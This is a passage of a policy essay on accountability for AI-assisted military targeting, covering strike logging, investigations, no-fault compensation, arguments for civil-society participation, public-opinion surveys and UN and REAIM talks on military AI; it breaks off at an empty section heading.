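Logging is the cheapest proposal. For each target, an army would record which software contributed, what it recommended, how old the underlying data was, who accepted the recommendation and how long they took. Bo suggests audit trails that nobody can alter undetected. Part of this already exists. Airwars reports that in 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. If that disclosure stayed attached to the target file through to the strike, "no way of knowing" would no longer be a credible answer. A secret log would help the army learn but do little for a bereaved family.

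States must already investigate possible violations of the law of war, so the proposals here concern how they do it. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* recommends using investigators from outside the unit involved, interviewing survivors by phone or video where visits are impossible, and publishing the full findings with few redactions. American rules already bar a unit from assessing civilian harm in which it was directly involved, but this bar doesn't cover the formal investigations that may follow. The Minab investigation had an outside general, but its findings still went unpublished. A legal deadline for publication would address that failure more directly than further rules on independence.

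Compensation without proof of fault would be the most far-reaching remedy. A family would have to show that a strike had killed or injured a civilian, but not that anyone had broken the law or that AI was involved. The al-Rawis would qualify on the facts the United States has already accepted. US payments already require no finding of fault, but they are discretionary, so the main change would be to give families a right to compensation.

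Such a scheme would still need a rule for cases like Jamaame. Allies who attack together could share the payment whenever one of them probably caused the death. Another option is for an army to pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the death. If a full payment were $20,000 and there were a 40% chance that the army caused each of ten deaths, each family would receive $8,000. The army would pay $80,000 in total, whereas under the present test it would pay nothing. Some money would go to people whom the army had not harmed, and in places controlled by an armed group, some could end up with the group's fighters.

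Payments of this size would matter a lot to a family but would hardly make an army more careful. At $20,000 each, payments for the 153 deaths in Yemen would total about $3.1 million, a trivial sum for the Pentagon. They would have more effect if the money came out of the budget of the command that chose the software, or if contracts made the supplier pay a share when its product contributed to the error. Suppliers would raise their prices, but an army could then compare the prices of less and more error-prone systems. Working out each party's share would require the log.

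Some families do not want payment. After an American strike near al-Hillah, Iraq, killed two men in December 2023, the military asked an aid organisation to help it offer their families payments. Each family replied that it wanted no further contact.

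## Arguments for and against including civil society and affected communities

Payments and inquiries come after people have died. Including the people at risk, or organisations acting for them, in earlier decisions might prevent some of the deaths. Advocates give four main reasons for including them: outsiders know things that armies don't, people at risk are entitled to a say, the officers who set the rules don't suffer from the errors, and armies leave their own failures out of the record. Each reason supports a different kind of participation, and usually less than advocates hope for.

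### What residents know

The practical argument for inclusion is that residents and outside researchers know things that armies often don't. Residents know which building is now a school, and researchers know how targeting software tends to fail. An army with this knowledge would kill fewer civilians by mistake, the argument goes, so it should ask them.

The school in Minab complicates this argument. Signs of the building's new use existed both in public and inside the military, but nobody updated the database entry that planners used. A report from a parent would have helped only if it had reached that database and someone had been obliged to check the building. More information is therefore of little use unless the military has a duty to act on it.

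Local groups and researchers could compile a map of schools, clinics and shelters, and the army could privately compare its target list with the map. If 40 of 1,000 targets matched and each match took an analyst two hours to check, 50 analysts working at the same time could finish in two hours. Secrecy is no objection to this procedure, because the army would disclose nothing about its targets.

An enemy could abuse the map by registering a barracks as a school. This is a serious objection if the army exempts every building on the map from attack. If a match only triggers a check, the objection is weak, because twenty false entries would delay the same analysts by two hours at most.

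Knowledge about people is more dangerous to share. Neighbours could tell an analyst that a man whose phone calls look suspicious only delivers bread to the barracks. But if they vouch for nine men in their street and not the tenth, they draw suspicion to him, and an armed group may treat the neighbours as informers. An attacker could also use engineers' list of the pumps a hospital depends on to cut off its water.

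Another objection is that outsiders don't understand the technology. *Pathways to Inclusion* (Gálvez Callirgos, 2025) studied 85 organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America that work on AI governance in general. Lack of technical expertise was one of their three main barriers, along with lack of money and not knowing when they could take part. Some outsiders do have the expertise. Airwars published its story about an AI kill chain jointly with the AI Now Institute, whose chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, explains how the flaws of one algorithm feed into the next. Designing a test of targeting software takes this kind of training, but an Arabic speaker without it can still warn the designers that "watermelon" sometimes literally means the fruit.

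### Does being at risk give people a right to a say?

A second argument rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. This argument would apply even if outsiders knew nothing useful. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces the principle to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". On this view, people who live in the areas being struck should be able to influence a decision to lower the score at which software marks them as targets, because few decisions affect people more severely.

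The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it led to strange results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections. Fung and Gray (2024) answer in *The All-Affected Principle* that influence can take weaker forms than a vote, such as standing to speak before a council or a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others.

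Philosophers dispute the all-affected principle even for peacetime decisions. Lagerspetz (2015) criticises it at length in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority with a vote can still lose, so a vote is poor protection for its most important interests. She also argues that giving outsiders influence can undermine a group's right to govern itself. Joseph Carens, writing about migration, thinks that what a state may decide matters more than who takes part in the decision.

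War makes these difficulties worse because the person a strike affects most is its target. If influence depended on how much people had at stake, a rocket crew would have the greatest say over whether to bomb it. Advocates can exclude fighters because only civilians are protected from deliberate attack, a rule that traditional just war theory shares with the law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But then the civilians' claim rests on their right not to be attacked rather than on being affected, a position close to that of Stilz and Carens. Stilz's point about self-government is also strong here, because a country under attack can't let the attacker's population decide how it defends itself. Its own people, living under the rockets, are affected too.

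The principle therefore can't justify giving enemy civilians a vote or a veto, but it can justify the weaker forms of influence, because a country can still defend itself while under a duty to consider civilians and answer their complaints. As Fung and Gray describe her position, Laura Valentini similarly thinks that decision-makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, but that being affected does not by itself entitle anyone to share in the decision. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024) she concludes that no single principle settles who should decide in every case.

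The self-government objection is much weaker in al-Qaim or Jamaame, where residents were not enemy civilians because the United States was attacking armed groups in countries whose governments it was not fighting. If their government permits foreign air strikes, it could require in return civilian-harm reviews in which residents can testify. This would give residents influence through a state that is supposed to represent them.

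A right to take part in decisions would not address every cause of harm. Clarissa Hayward argues, in another chapter that Fung and Gray summarise, that people often suffer from connected causes that nobody decided on. The school in Minab stayed on the target list because the military had never linked two databases. Nobody had chosen to keep it there, so parents with a seat on a committee would have had no proposal to vote against.

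### Who bears the cost of a low threshold

The officers who set the threshold for listing someone as a target probably worry more about missing a fighter who may attack their side than about wrongly listing a civilian on the other side. According to the incentives argument, they will therefore set the threshold too low unless someone with influence speaks for the civilians.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an officer lists a man whenever leaving him off the list would do more expected harm than putting him on it. The officer will then require a probability of at least

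p = wC / (M + wC)

that the man is a fighter, where M is the harm from missing a fighter, C the harm from wrongly listing a civilian, and w the weight the officer gives to harm on the other side. If C is four times M, an officer who counts everyone equally (w = 1) requires 80%. One who counts lives on the other side at a quarter of their value requires only 50%. The law doesn't set thresholds by this formula, but the formula shows that even a moderate bias can matter a great deal.

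Israel's decision after October 2023 to require one piece of human intelligence instead of two fits the argument, though fear and anger could also explain it. *Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, offers some evidence against the argument. In the study, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system and tended to resist its advice, especially when many bystanders were at risk. This suggests that they cared about civilians on the other side, or at least did not want to leave such decisions to a machine. But the people who use a system often don't set its threshold, and no lives were at stake in the experiment. The participants also resisted less when the software explained its advice, which would help civilians if the advice were sound but remove a safeguard if it weren't.

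Even if someone should speak for civilians, that person could work inside the military. Centcom had a team for this until the Pentagon cut it from ten people to one. An outside organisation does not depend on the Pentagon for its staff, although commanders can ignore it more easily than a colleague.

Outsiders have biases too. In *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) warns that without civil society, governance could fall largely to technology companies, whose interests don't always match those of communities. The same doubt applies to an organisation that cares only about people near the target. It would in effect set M at zero, and the formula would then require certainty, which no army has. The people harmed would be those whom the surviving fighters went on to attack. The argument therefore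 supports giving civilians an advocate but counts against letting that advocate decide alone.

### What outsiders find

The accountability argument has the best evidence. Armies investigate themselves, and they leave out facts that embarrass them or that they never recorded. Outsiders have found some of these facts. For example, reporters learned by asking that Centcom could not tell whether AI had helped select the target in al-Qaim. Armies should therefore let outsiders examine their use of AI and publish the findings.

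The outsiders in these cases needed records, not a place on a committee, and campaigners also ask for records. Human Rights Watch wants states to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to make AI targeting traceable and to disclose any harm it causes.

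Outsiders can also notice what officials leave off an agenda. In June 2026 the UN held a three-day exchange on military AI in Geneva. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, report that the official sessions concentrated on the law of war and said little about human rights law or the companies that supply the software. Delegates treated data as a neutral technical input, although some of it comes from mass surveillance. These subjects were left to side events. The omission is serious because, for someone whose phone records feed a score, the harm starts when the data is collected. But the three authors work for ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, which campaign on free expression and privacy, and people from affected communities, such as farmers from Jamaame, might have named other omissions.

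Outside investigators also make mistakes, and they look for strikes that harmed civilians rather than those that didn't. This is a reason for them to publish their sources, as Airwars does, so that an army can reply. A more serious limit is that publication comes after the deaths and doesn't force anyone to act, as the United States showed when it rejected the UN mission's report on Iran.

### Can organisations speak for the people at risk?

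Low-A-Chee, in *Why Civil Society Still Matters in Disarmament*, writes that civil society organisations "give those most at risk a voice". She also claims that civil society speaks for everyone in the world who needs a reliable supply of food, a home and schooling, but none of these people elected it. The organisations that Gálvez Callirgos surveyed include universities, and nearly half have more than 50 staff. Such organisations, even excellent ones, are unlikely to have the same priorities as a family in a bombed town.

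The all-affected principle can also count against civil society organisations. Jennifer Rubenstein argues for its inverse, that people unaffected by a decision should have no influence over it. According to Fung and Gray, she thinks this could mean that some international aid organisations should not exist in anything like their present form. On this view, campaigners in Geneva have a weaker claim to a say than the residents they speak about.

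Whether an organisation represents affected communities matters more for some claims than for others. A casualty recorder's report that a missile killed a 17-year-old girl is true or false whoever the recorder represents. But an organisation that says people in her town want the software banned needs to have asked them. Doubts about representation are therefore a weak objection to monitoring, but a strong one when organisations negotiate rules on other people's behalf. Those organisations could at least say how many residents they consulted and how they chose them.

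### What surveys have asked, and whom

Surveys could show what people want without relying on civil society organisations, but most are of people who are unlikely to be bombed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes to AI, found that only about 11.5% of the papers it covered dealt with security. Studies from the mid-2010s found majorities opposed to military AI, but a 2024 survey in Japan found growing acceptance.

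*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. In January 2026, 1,000 people in each of nine countries rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). One item read, "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes." Its average rating ranged from 4.67 in Britain to 5.41 in China, so people on the whole accepted this use. They were less comfortable with a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, which averaged 3.89 in Britain and 5.06 in Taiwan.

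The air-strike item doesn't mention errors or civilians, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much risk people would accept. In France, 29% of respondents didn't rate it. Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI, and a much stronger one than hawkish views on foreign policy. Many people may therefore have been giving their opinion of AI in general.

Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a US poll from 25 February 2026 in which 79% of respondents said that a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) gives the sample as 1,976 adults and reports that 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21% favoured deployment.

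Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March 2026. It found that 75% agreed and 11% disagreed with a similar statement, that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI.

These majorities do not settle much about targeting software, because its users already say that people make the decisions. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male is still making the final decision. Pollsters would learn more by asking how long a check should take, or how many civilians on a target list of 100 names would be too many. Opinion also depends on what other countries do. Gallup found that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% if other nations developed them first.

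Research on military officers mostly concerns whether they trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports how officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated hypothetical AI systems in October 2023. The systems varied in features such as precision, human control and who oversaw them. Officers trusted AI more when it was under international oversight, which weakens the claim that outside scrutiny would make soldiers reluctant to use such tools. But the officers were asked about AI that advises on strategy rather than on individual targets, and oversight by an international body is different from oversight by a campaign group or a residents' association.

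People in war zones have been asked far less often. The ICRC's *Millennials on War* (2019) is the main exception. Between June and October 2019, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 16,288 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries. Of these, 7,118 lived in Afghanistan, Colombia, Israel, Nigeria, Palestine, Syria or Ukraine, according to Ipsos' *Millennials on War* (2020). When asked what would happen if robots and drones replaced human combatants, 36% of the whole sample expected more civilian casualties, 32% fewer and 24% no difference. The ICRC describes these machines as "not controlled by humans", so the answers don't apply directly to software that advises an officer.

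The same survey shows why nobody should guess what people in war zones want. In the countries in conflict, people who had experienced war were more likely than others to say that captured enemies should be allowed to contact their relatives (66% compared with 52%), but also to see nuclear weapons as an effective deterrent (57% compared with 49%). In Syria, 78% agreed that digital technology can help meet the needs of war victims, so people consulted there might ask for better software as well as for bans.

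Interviews give a more immediate picture, but these are about drones. In Responsible Statecraft's *Militaries are drone-happy but populations are living in terror* (2026), a woman named Elena describes how a friend's son, on his way home from school, lay in bushes for about an hour while a drone circled low above him. The article adds that many Palestinians stay indoors because drones follow people around Gaza. People can't see AI that recommends targets, and neither account shows what they think of it.

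Nobody appears to have surveyed people in Gaza, Iran, Iraq, Somalia or Yemen about AI-assisted targeting, or asked them what part they would want in decisions about it. Research on mistakes also tends to survey people on the side that fires. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) examines how much Americans blame drone operators when an error kills civilians, a question the victims' relatives might answer differently.

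### Danger and the appearance of consent

Consulting people in these places could endanger them. In Gaza, facial recognition is used to track displaced people and control who receives aid, according to CIVICUS's *The lesson from Gaza is clear*. Iranian families already fear punishment for talking to foreigners about Minab. An army that scores people by their contacts could also use a list of participants as data. If one participant has a cousin in an armed group, everyone else at the meeting gains a suspicious contact. Organisers would have to keep participants' names from every armed force, including the one that asked for advice, and sometimes the only safe choice is not to hold the meeting.

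Being consulted can also work against critics who want the software banned, because a government can say that it listened and then buy the software anyway. Guyot and Moyes, who want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new rules exist, warn that international talks have been broadly permissive and risk "validating" a slide towards automated violence.

Taking part does not always imply approval. WILPF, which has opposed war since 1915, answered the UN's call for views on military AI with an antimilitarist position. The reply appears under WILPF's own name, so nobody can mistake it for support. But if a group helped an army choose a threshold for listing people as targets, and 6% of the people listed at that threshold were civilians, the group would seem to have accepted those civilians' deaths on their behalf. A group that refuses to take part keeps its position clear, but it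 leaves the details to people who want the software.

### Five forms of participation

The strength of these objections depends heavily on what outsiders are allowed to do. An army can inform them of what it does, or consult them and then decide alone. It can also let them monitor its conduct by checking records and publishing what they find, draft rules with them, or give them a veto.

| Form | Where it could work | Where it fails, and why |
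|---|---|---|
| Informing | Procurement, test results in outline, findings after a strike | Current rules of engagement, because an enemy could exploit them |
| Consulting | What to test for, maps of civilian sites, general policy in peacetime, treaty texts | Single strikes, for lack of time; places where participants face reprisals |
| Monitoring | Repeating tests, reviewing strikes, checking that states keep to a treaty | Live operations, because of secrecy |
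| Co-drafting | Test methods, reporting duties in contracts, procedures for reviews, treaties | Error thresholds and limits on civilian deaths, because of doubts about consent and representation |
| Veto | No stage, for a private organisation | Every stage, because nobody authorised the organisation and it would not bear the cost of attacks it failed to prevent |

An army has no time to consult outsiders before striking a missile launcher that is about to move, but most other decisions leave time for it. Armies take years to buy software, and the base in Minab had probably been on American target lists for years. Consultation is harder when the rules change suddenly. Israel issued its order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths per strike on the day of the Hamas attack, when no government would have stopped to consult anyone. Rules that outsiders helped to write in peacetime may be dropped on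 the first day of a war. Those rules could still require the army to record who changed the limits and to have the change reviewed within a fixed time.

The risk that an enemy will exploit published information depends on how detailed the information is. If an army announced that it would accept 20 civilian deaths in a strike, its enemy could shield a building by moving 21 civilians into it. If the army published error rates by terrain, the enemy could learn where to hide. An overall error rate would reveal much less, as would a statement of which software contributed to a past strike that killed someone.

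An army could let a few security-cleared outsiders see the full test results. This would answer the secrecy objection but worsen the problem of representation, because the reviewers would not be allowed to discuss what they had seen with the people at risk. They are better suited to checking the army's figures than to conveying what residents want. After a strike, much less needs to stay secret, and the people it affected are the witnesses. Residents therefore have the strongest claim to take part themselves, rather than through organisations acting for them, when strikes are reviewed.

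Most of the practical objections do not apply to treaty-making, because negotiators do not have to decide within minutes and the drafts contain no target lists. Doubts about representation and consent remain, but organisations can propose wording without controlling the outcome, since only states can agree to be bound by a treaty. Even so, Low-A-Chee reports that several states question or want to restrict civil society's role in arms-control debates.

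## Who takes part in international talks on military AI

The UN held its first meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, but the United States stayed away. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, General Assembly resolution 80/58 opened the meeting to the "full participation" of civil society, academia and industry as well as states.

Finding out who influenced the talks requires following proposals until governments adopt, weaken or drop them, because attendance lists show only who was present. The clearest example of a proposal on military AI that was included in an adopted UN text came from governments. The campaigners' main demand, a halt to AI-based targeting, has made no progress so far.

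### Three summits, fewer signatures

Before 2024, governments discussed military AI mostly outside the UN, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The best-known talks are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Military officers, companies, academics and campaigners attend, but only governments endorse the closing document.

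About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in 2023. The hosts had not invited Russia, and Israel attended without endorsing the text. TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* reports that about 60 governments backed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, while roughly 30 that had sent representatives, including China, did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 states signed the joint declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number of states present at 80, while Tiền Phong's *Mỹ, Trung Quốc không ký tuyên bố chung*, citing Reuters, gives 85.

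It is hard to blame the missing signatures at A Coruña on campaigners asking for too much. A UN researcher had warned in Seoul that many countries would not engage if the process went "too fast, too soon", but the A Coruña text was mild. It called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, rigorous testing and better training, and for states to share information about oversight as far as their security allowed. Tiền Phong reports that some delegates attributed the missing signatures to differences in strategy and a changed international climate.

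UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, helped run regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 that included governments with little say in how the large military powers use AI. One of the 2024 meetings took place in Nairobi, Kenya, which borders Somalia. However, the participants were mainly officials, who may know little about what a family in the Somali town of Jamaame wants.

### How the subject reached the UN

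The Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024) traces the UN's first resolution on military AI to the call to action from The Hague. Governments wrote both the call and the resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) lists 22 sponsors of the draft, all of them states, including the United States. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

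In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that stressed "the importance of a multi-stakeholder approach" and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and summarise them in a report. Organisations had until April 2025 to submit their views, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control all did.

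The United Nations report uses the label "civil society" broadly in its contents list. The replies under that heading include one from AutoNorms, a university research project in Denmark, and one from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government had set up. Both may have made useful points, but neither represents people who live under air strikes. Written replies take little effort to send and anyone can read them later, but no state has to answer them.

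In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, which had a new president and had supported the previous year's resolution, voted against it, as did Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation said the text risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

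Iran abstained, as it had in the 2024 committee vote. Less than three months after the second abstention, an American missile hit the school in Minab. People at risk from foreign air strikes are supposed to be represented at the UN by their own government, but that government may have other priorities. Iran's rulers, for example, may not want limits on their own use of AI.

### Three days in Geneva

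Joris and colleagues report that the June 2026 exchange had thirteen sessions, and that only one hour of the official programme dealt with proposals for new rules. Most of the invited discussants were specialists in the law of war. Israel and most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part, although they were best placed to explain how the software works in practice.

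Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants agreed that they should meet again, but on little else. They had no text to negotiate because resolution 80/58 asked only for a factual summary by UNODA.

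South Korea's ambassador suggested that states use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next. On 30 October the First Committee approved a new resolution, again led by South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports for a South Korean government website that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The full Assembly votes on such texts after the committee and normally confirms them.

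GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the June exchange could grow into a single permanent forum, though the great powers' reluctance makes this difficult. The United States told the committee in October that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The next REAIM summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

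In October 2026, UNIDIR launched a forum for governments, firms, researchers and civil society. It also began consulting defence technology companies, software developers and investors on "practical, voluntary guidelines" for industry, according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. Because the guidelines are voluntary, nobody will be able to enforce them against the companies that help write them. UNIDIR's new AI centre runs both projects and receives money from all five major nuclear powers. This doesn't prove that the centre favours those countries, and their funding may keep them involved.

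### Why the talks on autonomous weapons leave advisory software out

The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for much longer. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls that the subject came up in a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, an independent expert who advised the UN Human Rights Council. Stop Killer Robots, now a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has campaigned for binding rules since 2013. Outsiders therefore had real influence in helping to put autonomous weapons on the agenda, even though states still had no treaty 13 years later.

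The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. In September 2026, experts from these states agreed to define an autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, according to the Greek site InfoCom. The definition excludes Maven, Gospel and Lavender as long as an officer approves each attack, presumably even if the officer takes only 20 seconds to do so.

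A treaty based on this definition could push armies towards careless approval. If it banned drones that pick out and attack people by themselves, an army could add a screen and an operator who presses "accept", then argue that a person has intervened. Negotiators could prevent this by specifying what the operator must know and how much time they need. Such a rule would also be a useful model for advisory software, which the treaty wouldn't directly cover.

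When the General Assembly asked for views on military AI in 2024, it deliberately left autonomous weapons out of the focus because they already had a forum. As a result, states have a mandate to draft rules in the talks on autonomous weapons, but are only holding a dialogue on advisory software, which has already played a part in attacks on thousands of targets.

Most states wanted a stronger mandate than the one agreed in Geneva. On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 5 against and 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Three weeks later in Geneva, where decisions need consensus, the same majority could not secure negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations on a rulebook. The conference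 instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate".

Campaigners and the ICRC wanted the process to finish within one year, the United States proposed five, and the conference set a deadline of two. That is closer to what the campaigners wanted, but many governments were also impatient, so the result doesn't show that the campaigners changed anyone's position.

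### The demand for a halt, and the replies

For advisory software, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states had met several conditions. The systems could not use data gathered in violation of human rights, their outputs would have to be traceable, and their speed and scale would have to stay within what users can mentally handle. An army could meet the last condition only by limiting how many targets each person reviews, and that number is central to the problem in Gaza.

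Article 36 makes a similar demand and adds that people should have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in targeting systems. A resident of Gaza would struggle to exercise this right against an army that collects the data secretly. A rule barring companies from handing over their customers' records would be easier to enforce.

The ICRC wants a human being to judge each attack, but it is less strict about advisory software than about autonomous weapons. Its clearest calls for bans concern autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and those that attack people directly.

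States that oppose a halt say that AI can save lives and that existing law already governs it. The Dutch government wants more international agreement, but in its 2025 statement to the First Committee, *UNGA 1C80*, it also said that AI "in the right hands" can protect civilians and prevent wars. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered.

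"Imagined" is too strong, because Maven reportedly spotted the shepherd whom the analyst took 40 seconds to notice. But the moratorium would not obviously forbid that use, because software that warns a crew about a passer-by is not the basis for choosing a target. The more difficult objection is that frightened or angry soldiers may be worse than the software at choosing targets, and neither side has the comparative error rates that would settle this.

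The argument from existing law is also partly right. Campaigners agree that the duties to verify targets and take precautions already apply, but they doubt that commanders will read "feasible" strictly when software gives them hundreds of targets a day. States could address this without a new treaty by agreeing on guidance for how long a check should take, or what an officer must be able to see.

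The proposed moratorium had been on record for weeks or months when states drafted their October resolution, but Nguyen's account of the resolution mentions only the dialogue, not a moratorium. The sponsors probably never seriously considered including one, since it would have lost them many of their 171 votes. A promise to keep talking did not have this problem, because South Korea and most participants already supported it.

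### What it takes to get into the room

Rules on who may speak differ from rules on who decides, and outsiders do much better under the first.

| Forum | What organisations can do | Who settles the text |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | Attend and hold sessions | Governments, each of which chooses whether to endorse it |
| Secretary-General's report | Send written views | UN staff, who summarise the replies |
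| Geneva exchange, June 2026 | Attend and speak | UNODA, which writes a factual summary |
| General Assembly's First Committee | Speak in time set aside for them | States, by majority vote |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | Attend open sessions and speak if the chair allows | Member states, by consensus |

An organisation normally needs formal status to have regular access to the UN, and it gets that status through a committee of 19 states. Any of them can hold up an application for years by asking further questions. A large rights group can wait, but a residents' association formed after an air strike probably won't apply.

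Visas are a more basic obstacle. The First Committee meets in New York, and in 2025 the United States stopped admitting most people from Somalia, Iran and Yemen. That December it extended the ban to Syrians and holders of Palestinian travel documents. Diplomats are exempt, so a bombed country's government can attend, but most of its people cannot. The American ban does not apply to meetings in Geneva, but most of the same people need a Swiss visa.

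If a week in Geneva cost $3,000, sending one person to six week-long sessions would cost $18,000, a lot for a small association. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reported in 2025 that the UN's cash shortage has also led to disputes over the meetings themselves. Remote participation would help with costs and visas, but it wouldn't protect an Iranian parent from reprisals at home.

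Interpreters at formal sessions work in six languages, including Arabic but not Somali, Persian or Hebrew. Much of the bargaining happens during informal drafting, which is usually in English. In November 2026, several formal meetings on autonomous weapons were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, and negotiators reached their compromise in a session that ran past 4 a.m., according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). When talks move to closed sessions, campaigners depend on friendly delegates to tell them which wording is at risk.

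### Landmines, cluster bombs and explosive weapons in towns

Civil society has shaped weapons law before, most famously on landmines. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. States failed to agree on a ban under the same consensus-based convention that now covers autonomous weapons, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside that convention. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines. The campaign had documented injuries, lobbied governments and spoken in the negotiations, and it shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

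The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, came about in a similar way. Survivors lobbied delegates as a group called the Ban Advocates. They had asked for a role in planning assistance to victims, and Article 5 of the treaty obliges states to "closely consult with and actively involve" victims and their organisations in that planning. But the campaign lost an important argument over Article 21, which lets members take part in joint military operations with countries that still use cluster munitions, a concession to allies of the United States.

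Targeting software is harder to campaign against than these weapons. A deminer can photograph a mine and show it to a minister, but nothing in the crater at al-Qaim showed whether an algorithm had picked the target. A ban is also difficult to define, because software that ranks targets may share its map and data with software that plans fuel deliveries. Inspectors would also find it harder to count copies of a program than mines in a warehouse.

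A weapons treaty can have an effect even if major users don't join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but the legal trade in antipersonnel mines nearly stopped, partly because buying them had become shameful. This kind of pressure works only if outsiders can tell who uses the weapon, and it can fade. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty.

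The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas is a closer comparison, because it deals with how armies fight rather than with an object they own. Ireland led the drafting and took comments from organisations, including a campaign network that included Article 36. The network wanted states to commit to avoid using explosive weapons with wide-area effects in towns. In the final text, states promised to help avoid civilian harm by "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from such use. The words "as appropriate" leave the decision to the army. Campaigners had more success with the commitment to collect data on indirect harm.

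A declaration on AI-assisted targeting could begin in the same way, with a promise to record what the software contributed to each strike. This would give outsiders some of the evidence they lack, and it would not require defining a banned weapon. The United States endorsed the 2022 declaration, but in 2025 it voted against a resolution whose main practical step was a three-day discussion.

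## How outside groups influence military practice

Campaigners have won little at the UN on targeting software, but other outsiders deal with armed forces directly. Casualty recorders send them reports of deaths, aid agencies register hospitals with them, researchers advise defence ministries, and some engineers refuse to build the software. Most of these channels began without AI, but their record shows what armies do with outside information.

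### Claims about deaths in Iraq and Syria

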